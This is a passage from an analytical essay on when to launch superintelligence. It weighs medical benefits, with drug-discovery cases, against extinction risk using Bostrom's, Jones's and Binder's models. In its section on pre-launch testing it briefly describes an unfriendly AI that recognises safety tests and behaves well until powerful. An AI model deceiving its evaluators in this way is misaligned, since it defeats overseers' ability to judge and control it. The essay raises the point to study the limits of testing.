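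Nobody has yet built the molecular factories Bostrom had in mind, while AI has advanced rapidly, so humanity already seems to be following his preferred order. Engineered pandemics are a more pressing danger today, and the order there is less favourable because, as Bostrom warns in his 2026 paper on timing, AI systems just short of AGI could help more people make bioweapons. Hurrying towards superintelligence would bring that danger forward, although it might also shorten the dangerous period.

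### Decades of biology in a few years

Bostrom's 2003 paper says little about how a superintelligence would cure diseases, but Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a mechanism. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such an AI is near the low end of what people call superintelligence.

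Amodei thinks biology advances mainly through a few discoveries that give scientists new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that scientists make about one such discovery a year, that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. AI would serve as those researchers, choosing experiments and having robots or people carry them out, as the head of a laboratory does.

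Amodei gives several reasons to think that talent is the bottleneck for major discoveries in biology. The same few people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AIs could work on them in parallel. Amodei concludes that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

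He doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because he thinks other things limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.
- Some data do not exist yet, and thinking harder does not produce them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
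- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people restrict what researchers can do.
- Physical laws set limits that no one can get around.

Amodei expects the compressed century to bring reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a human lifespan of about 150 years, and possibly a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths. The cancer prediction goes further than the trend he cites for it, a fall in death rates of about 2% a year. At that rate, cancer deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. New kinds of treatment could beat the trend, but the prediction then depends on treatments nobody has invented yet.

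### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay in building it would mean tens of millions of lives lost. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds it. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

He therefore objects to comparing the launch of superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. He compares it instead to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. If the patient refuses the operation, he will die before long. Postponing it might give him time to find a better surgeon, but he might die first.

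Most of the deaths caused by delaying a superintelligence would happen years later, when its treatments would otherwise have been available. Suppose new treatments reach the public ten years after the launch. Delaying the launch by a year would delay the treatments by a year too, and the victims would be the people who die during that extra year, more than a decade from now. There may be as many of them as will die this year, but ordinary medicine will have improved by then, which could lower the number.

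### What AI has done for medicine so far

AI already helps to invent drugs, and a few of these drugs have reached phase III trials, the large trials that are usually the last before approval. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that it was starting a phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a target, then used generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it.

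In an earlier trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. The average rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, reports that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment. The new trial will follow 320 patients for a year.

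Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along. It came from AI-guided discovery, according to Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results*. In a phase III trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those on an existing pill, Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026*. American regulators are due to decide whether to approve zasocitinib by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

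Successes like these attract more attention than failures, so the overall record is more informative. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Nearly 90% succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with 40–65% of drugs historically. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual.

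*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) attributes the difference to what each phase tests. AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. But a drug's effectiveness depends on whether its target drives the disease, and AI has not yet made researchers better at judging that. Even the phase I advantage may come partly from the choice of projects, because many AI projects have stuck to well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common.

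### From a molecule to a patient

Finding a molecule is only an early step in developing a drug. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from the choice of a target to approval. Clinical development alone takes a median of 8.3 years, and only about 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase I are eventually approved. If AI raised the phase I success rate to 90% and changed nothing else, the share approved would rise to between 11% and 18%.

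The table shows how much faster drug development would become under different assumptions, starting from a drug that takes 12.5 years in all.

| Assumption | Years per drug | Complete attempts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 12.5 | 0 |
| Work before trials is ten times faster | 8.7 | 1 |
| Trials are also twice as fast | 4.6 | 2 |
| Work before trials is ten times faster and trials take one year | 1.4 | 7 |

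Companies can develop many drugs at once, so AI could increase the number of new drugs without making any single one arrive much sooner. But researchers often learn from one trial what to try in the next. If each attempt takes nearly nine years, they get only one round of learning in a decade. Amodei's prediction therefore depends on trials becoming much shorter.

He expects this to happen because trials are slow largely when drugs barely work. Larger effects do need smaller trials, since the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. If a trial needs 320 patients to detect a certain benefit, it needs only about 36 to detect one three times as large. Approval can also be quick, as it was for the first Covid vaccines, which regulators approved after about nine months.

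Safety testing is harder to speed up. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, and researchers must wait five years to observe harm that takes five years to appear. Amodei hopes AI will build better laboratory models or simulations of the body that make some of this testing unnecessary, but people would first have to check the simulations against real patients.

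After a treatment is approved, someone still has to make it and get it to patients. A year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing diseases, because economies depend on institutions and people's choices. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 would grow to only about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, so catching up would take the full ten years.

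### What only a superintelligence could provide

If a weaker AI could also deliver a benefit, that benefit is no reason to accept the risks of superintelligence. If weaker AI and ordinary medicine could eventually prevent half of today's deaths and a superintelligence could prevent 90%, only the extra 40 percentage points would count in favour of superintelligence. Each day of delay would then lead to 68,000 additional deaths, not 153,000.

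The table gives a rough division. The right-hand column is partly guesswork, because nobody knows how far weaker systems can go.

| Benefit | What weaker or narrower AI could contribute | What might need a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Treating particular diseases | Finding targets and designing molecules | Understanding a disease well enough to cure it at the first attempt |
| Health in poor countries | Planning the delivery of treatments that already exist | Making treatments so cheap and simple that delivery hardly matters |
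| Stopping ageing | Finding promising drugs and ways to measure ageing | Perhaps most of the work |
| Preventing pandemics | Detecting new viruses and designing vaccines | Stopping a skilled attacker anywhere in the world |
| Preventing nuclear war | Helping inspectors to verify treaties | Disarming states against their will |
| Uploading minds | Mapping small pieces of brain tissue | Nearly all of the work |

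Better health in poor countries is probably the benefit that depends least on superintelligence. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s without AI, and many people still die for lack of treatments that have existed for decades. Disarming states by force probably depends on superintelligence the most. Bostrom's 2003 list of technologies a superintelligence might develop includes weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Such weapons could end the threat of nuclear war, but they would also give their holder something close to a decisive strategic advantage, so people could enjoy the benefit only if they trusted whoever controlled the weapons.

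Bostrom also mentioned that "specialized superintelligences", able to think only about a restricted set of problems, might be feasible. DeepMind's AlphaFold, an early example of a narrow system that outperforms people, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot make plans of its own. Two of its creators won a share of a Nobel Prize for this work. Developers might build similar systems for toxicology or vaccine design without creating anything able to take over the world. However, a system that could design new poisons or viruses would still be dangerous if misused.

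Amodei doubts that narrow tools would be enough, since the tenfold speed-up he predicts would come from AI that does everything a biologist does. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that the powerful AI he described in the earlier essay is the same AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. If he is right, people can't have the whole compressed century without building AI that is capable enough to be dangerous. They can still have part of it, because rentosertib and zasocitinib came from systems far less capable than the ones he fears.

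### A test on one disease

Pulmonary fibrosis shows how much weaker AI might contribute to a cure. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding rentosertib's target to choosing a molecule for further development. Insilico says this early stage of drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years. So AI has already saved one to two and a half years, and an AI that did this stage instantly could save only another 18 months.

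Most of the remaining delay comes from testing. If the phase III trial takes a year to recruit patients, a year to treat them, and a year for analysis and approval, rentosertib would reach the public in mid-2029. By then, about half the people diagnosed when the trial began would have died. A superintelligence could help these people only if it found a drug so effective that a short trial was enough, or persuaded regulators to trust its simulations.

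A superintelligence could also make new drugs less likely to fail. Most drugs that enter phase II fail, usually because the target matters less than researchers thought, and a superintelligence might understand scarring well enough to choose the right target at the start. It might also find a way to restore scarred lungs, whereas the drugs approved so far only slow the damage. If rentosertib works well, a superintelligence could only improve on it. These patients have much more to gain from superintelligence if the drug fails, though weaker AI could also keep looking for other targets.

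### A test on ageing

Ageing is a better case for superintelligence, because curing diseases one at a time adds few years to people's lives. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved everyone's risk would therefore give each person the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years to the average life. Cancer causes about one death in six, so by the same reasoning a cure for all cancers would add only about two years. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 this way would require cutting the risk of death at every age more than 600-fold. Such long lives are realistic only if researchers can slow or reverse ageing itself.

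Amodei argues that doubling the human lifespan would continue a trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century. But much of that rise, as he acknowledges, came from preventing childhood deaths, and it did not require anyone to age more slowly. The longest human life on record is 122 years. He has better evidence from animals, since some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles live for 200 years.

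Testing is also harder for ageing than for lung disease. A trial could show within a few years whether a drug lowers the death rate of 75-year-olds, but not whether a 30-year-old who takes it will live to 150. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological measure of ageing, which would let researchers judge a drug in months. Drugs would have to be able to improve this measure only by slowing ageing. Hair colour, for example, would be a poor measure because dye changes it without making anyone younger. Researchers would need to follow people for decades to fully confirm the measure, and more intelligence would not shorten that wait.

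Nobody knows whether solving ageing requires a superintelligence. Insilico reports that blocking TNIK reduced some markers of ageing in cells, but says this does not establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing drug. Bostrom says in his 2026 paper that weaker AI, or medicine without AI, could produce a breakthrough, though he thinks this is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. Such a breakthrough would weaken the case for haste even before it reached patients. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years without AGI. They could then spend 50 years making superintelligence safer and face no greater risk of death than they would by waiting less than ten years today.

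## Calculations that weigh the benefits against extinction

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom considers a superintelligence that might either kill everyone or save most people from dying of old age. He tries to work out how large a risk is worth taking and how long people should wait for a smaller one. He adopts the person-affecting view, so he counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live. He argues only that this view may be one part of a more plausible one, not that it is correct.

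Bostrom's models build on his comparison of AI development to heart surgery, which he offers in reply to Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison to Russian roulette. When a patient should have the operation depends on how likely he is to die while waiting, how fast surgeons are improving, how much longer and better he would live afterwards, and how much he dislikes taking risks. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the models.

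Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the size of the benefit as well as the size of the risk. For example, a person with 40 years left to live who takes a one-in-six risk of immediate death gains years on average if surviving means living more than 48 years from now instead of 40.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate stayed constant, life expectancy would be one divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years.

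If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At this limit, everyone dies at once in 97 cases out of 100. The average stays at 40 years only because people live so long in the other three.

The limit falls sharply if superintelligence extends life by less. If it adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Amodei's predicted lifespan of 150 would give a 30-year-old another 120 years and put the limit at 67%. But a small chance of a complete cure for ageing raises it again. If a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years of remaining life and otherwise gave them 60, the average would be 194 years and the limit 79%.

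The limit also rises if a successful launch improves the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is worthwhile if x is below 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀). If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

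These limits apply to the chance of extinction. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might well leave some or all people alive, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher than these limits.

### How long to wait

People need not choose between now and never. They can wait while researchers make AI safer, although some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom models this choice with the two death rates and three further quantities:

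- *t* is the number of years until the launch.
- p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of about 0.105.

The risk after *t* years is p₀e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

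The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

The best time to launch is when another year of delay would lose more expected years of life than it would add. If the risk of extinction is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, about 2.5% of people die during a one-year delay, and each loses a 50% chance of 1,400 years of life. That is an average loss of 17.5 years per person across the whole population. But the delay also lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, which adds about 70 years per person, so it is better to wait. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year of delay loses 31.5 years per person and adds only 14, so it is better to launch.

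The gain and the cost balance when the derivative of E(t) is zero, which happens when the risk has fallen to

p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Solving for *t* gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)).

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best time to launch is immediately.

If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and the risk falls by 10% a year, the gains and losses from waiting balance at a threshold risk of 18.6%. A starting risk of 50% takes about 9.4 years to fall that far, and a starting risk of 20% takes about eight months. A starting risk of 5% is already below the threshold, so waiting would lose more life than it saved. The threshold doesn't depend on today's date, so planners who repeated the calculation every year with the same assumptions would not keep postponing the launch.

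If the risk of extinction starts at 50%, an immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and a launch after 9.4 years gives them about 910. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2%, but in the model more than half of the people alive today would have died by then, and the average would be only about 670.

The table applies the formula to other rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once if the risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
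|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years instead of 31 for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but this seems to be a mistake, since it does not match his formula.

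Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a risk of 50% falls by only 1% a year, a year's delay reduces it by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so there is no reason to wait. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops to about 1% in less than two years, and the remaining risk is then too small to justify the deaths that would occur during further delay. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest waits, but for a starting risk of 50%, no rate justifies waiting more than about 9.6 years.

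These short waits depend on assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate matches the average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future, implying that 22% of the people alive today will die within ten years. About 62 million people die each year out of more than eight billion, or roughly 0.75%. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers the threshold from 19% to 6%. The best wait then rises from 9.4 to about 20 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from eight months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the correct waits are somewhat shorter than these, but still much longer than Bostrom's.

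### Discounting, better lives and dislike of risk

Bostrom then changes what people care about. Many people value a year of life less the further away it is, even if they are sure to live to see it. If they discount each year by a rate ρ, then ρ joins m₀ and r in the formula:

t* = (1/r) ln(p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)).

Discounting reduces the value of superintelligence's benefits, which lie mostly in the distant future. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as valuable. In the launch-or-never case, this cuts the highest tolerable risk from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore assumes that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

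If life after the launch is also better, the potential benefit increases further. But even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at any risk, because people would still want the best possible chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the highest risk at which launching immediately is best never exceeds 34%, however good life after the launch would be. Someone facing a 50% risk should still wait about three and a half years.

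People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a utility function, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), in which *x* is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and γ measures aversion to risk. He takes a γ of 0.26 from studies in health economics. People with that value would accept the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining life by at least about 2.6.

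The table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
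| People also dislike risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

The changes partly cancel out, and from a starting risk of 50% the best wait stays between about seven and eleven years. But discounting matters a lot when safety progress is slow. If a risk of 50% falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once without discounting, but to wait 29 years with a discount rate of 3%.

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on whether life after the launch is better or only longer. From a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is longer but no better, because impatient people then have less reason to hurry. If life is also twice as good, they want the improvement soon, and the same increase shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

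### A pause after AGI arrives

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, and safety research may not progress at a steady pace. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until AGI becomes technically possible and a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers first have the finished system to study, and to slow as they run out of easy improvements.

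In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. If launch is then paused, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that. A risk that starts at 50% is down to 39% when AGI arrives, 27% after 0.3 years of the pause, and 20% a year later. The best time to launch is 1.3 years into the pause, because waiting five more years would reduce the risk only to about 16%, which does not make up for the deaths and postponed benefits during the wait.

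If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to get it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But hurrying means giving up five years of safety work before AGI arrives, so the launch would carry a risk of 26% instead of 20%. For a starting risk of 80%, the best plan in the same scenario is to let AGI arrive on schedule and then pause for 2.2 years.

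Nobody has measured any of these rates. Waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because his assumed rate of progress drops at those points. His recommendation to hurry towards AGI and then pause mostly restates his assumption that safety research goes faster with a finished AGI than without one. That assumption is reasonable, but without it there would be no special reason to hurry and then pause.

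The death rate might also change once AGI is near. In one case, AGI is available now, the risk is 50% and the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already reduced death rates to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would lengthen to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate and 14.9 years at 1.5%. If new weapons or wars doubled the death rate instead, more people would die during a pause. For a starting risk of 20%, the best pause would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, because new treatments take years to reach patients.

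### Testing before launch

The calculations so far assume that the people in charge know the risk exactly. In Bostrom's most elaborate model, they know only that the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They test the system whenever safety work has reduced its risk by another fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its risk at the time.

The average of the seven possibilities is 50% before any test. Ignoring safety work done in the meantime, one pass would lower the estimate to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The tests are good at exposing very risky systems, but they distinguish poorly between a 10% risk and a 20% risk because systems of both kinds pass most of the time.

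When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results so far, rather than a fixed date. The table compares the best fixed pause with the best rule in three of Bostrom's scenarios, which differ in when AGI arrives and how quickly safety improves.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
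|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, slower safety progress | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| AGI now, faster safety progress | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI in five years, faster safety progress | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Tests make people better off in every scenario, but they don't always make the launch safer. In the middle row, they lead to an earlier launch at a slightly higher average risk, because people stop delaying the launch of systems that keep passing.

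Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The results must also depend on how dangerous the AI really is. If an unfriendly AI recognised the tests and behaved well until it was powerful, as Yudkowsky and colleagues feared in 2010, it would pass as easily as a safe one. People who followed Bostrom's rule would then become more confident each time it passed and launch it sooner than if they had never tested it.

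### The old, the young and the worse off

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the 40-year average. For someone who expects to live five more years, m₀ is 1/5. If risk falls by 10% a year, the formula then favours launching immediately at any risk below 65%.

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is in the opposite position. She already has the death rate that superintelligence would give everyone else, so she loses almost nothing by waiting over the next few years. She would want the launch only once her risk of dying had risen enough to matter. If her yearly risk stays at 0.07% until she is 30 and then doubles every eight years, and the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, her best launch date is nearly 30 years away. By then the risk of catastrophe would be under 3%.

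Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, and thinks it favours an earlier launch. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or very ill cannot wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but their life expectancy is so much lower that their people still have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries.

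Prioritarianism's effect on the launch date depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner, but if they are those who have lived the fewest years, the young get extra weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with only one dose available, and does not think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived fewer years.

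Among these measures, the strongest challenge to an early launch is the idea that a life is complete at about 70. On this view, an 80-year-old gains little from living longer, while a failed launch could take decades from a child, so the best waits would be much longer. Bostrom suspects that people find the idea attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, old people value their lives more than others suppose. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

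People care about their families as well as themselves. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Extinction against economic growth

The economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against wealth, and finds wealth a much weaker reason to accept that risk than long life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. People must decide how long to use it.

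Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. A 1% risk of losing all future life is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. Once it is worth ten times their annual consumption, the 1% risk offsets the 10% gain, and they should stop.

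How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number he also calls γ, though this one applies to consumption rather than years of life. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, well-being is 6 today in the units Jones uses and can never exceed 7.

| γ | How long to use the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
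|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With a γ of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk costs 12% of consumption from the start, and they should never turn the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Because doubling a guess changes the result from 40 years to zero, the model can't be used to decide what to do, but it is useful for finding out which guesses matter.

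Jones's second model is closer to the launch of a superintelligence, because the whole risk of extinction comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In the model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite overnight. It may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

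| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is not worth a 10% risk of extinction. At a γ of 2, it would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that increase. Jones finds a γ of 1 unappealing because, at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Economists often use values above 1.

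The value of longer lives is not capped in the same way. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern whether people are alive. At a γ of 2, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, nearly as much as if growth also rose to 10%. So Jones and Bostrom largely agree that the person-affecting case for superintelligence depends on medicine. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would lengthen lives much has little reason to accept a large risk for its other benefits, unless they think extra wealth stays valuable however rich people get.

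Jones compares using AI with never using it, and notes that waiting for a safer version might be better. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected the code, which had settled on answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

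On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes the lives of everyone who would have lived later, and Bostrom's earlier work reached very different conclusions. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that delaying technology wastes resources that future people could have used, but that reducing existential risk matters far more. As Bostrom now summarises it, even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely.

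If a civilisation that survives will flourish for a billion years, delaying its start by a year loses one billionth of its value, whereas cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That cut in risk is worth a delay of ten million years. On the person-affecting view, the same delay would be pointless, because everyone alive today would die long before it ended.

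This does not mean that humanity should wait ten million years. Other dangers could destroy it first, and a superintelligence might remove them. In a 2021 model, which Bostrom also summarises, Binder weighs the risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage each year than other dangers lower humanity's chance of surviving until then. If *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and the risk from superintelligence falls at the yearly rate *r*, humanity should launch when that risk reaches h/(h + r).

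This is almost the same as Bostrom's threshold, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the death rate after a successful launch were zero, the only difference would be that Bostrom's formula uses the chance that a person dies this year, while this one uses the chance that humanity goes extinct this year, which is far smaller. The table compares the results when *h* is 0.1%, an illustrative value, and the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year.

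| Starting risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |

People who want to maximise humanity's chance of survival should launch superintelligence only when the risk has fallen to about 0.9%, while under Bostrom's model it is best to launch at 19%. The difference is much larger when safety progress is slow. If a risk of 50% falls by 0.1% a year and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.01% a year, it is best to wait about 1,700 years on the impersonal view, but to launch today on the person-affecting view without discounting.

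Someone who cares about both present and future people would choose a date in between. Suppose they value humanity's survival as much as long lives for everyone alive today, and AI is the only extinction risk. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would do best to wait about 17 years, when the risk at launch would be about 9%. Even this moderate concern for the future nearly doubles Bostrom's wait and halves the risk.

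The impersonal view favours an earlier launch if other dangers are great. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the threshold would rise from 0.9% to 8.7%, and the best wait if the starting risk is 50% would fall from 38 to 17 years. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, in a paper Bostrom cites, that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening this period, even if it raised the risk at first.

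A government may also decide based on its own survival. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, it would accept a launch risk of up to 8.7%, even when the best threshold for humanity is 0.9%. Safety research that cut the risk from 15% to 8% would make a launch safer, but it would also lead that government to launch long before the rest of the world should want it to.

In Jones's model, concern for the future does not always favour caution. When AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls towards zero as people give more weight to the future. But when it also halves the death rate, giving the future almost as much weight as the present raises the tolerable risk above 90%. This is because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the calculation includes the well-being of the extra people. In a simpler example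 with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and someone who wants to maximise total well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%.

Both of these results assume that if humanity doesn't get the longer lives now, it never will. If waiting a century would bring the same lifespans at a risk of 1%, humanity would lose a hundred years of larger populations out of a future that might last millions of years. People who care about that whole future should then wait, even though most people alive today would die before the treatments arrived.

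## Why the benefits do not settle the question of safety

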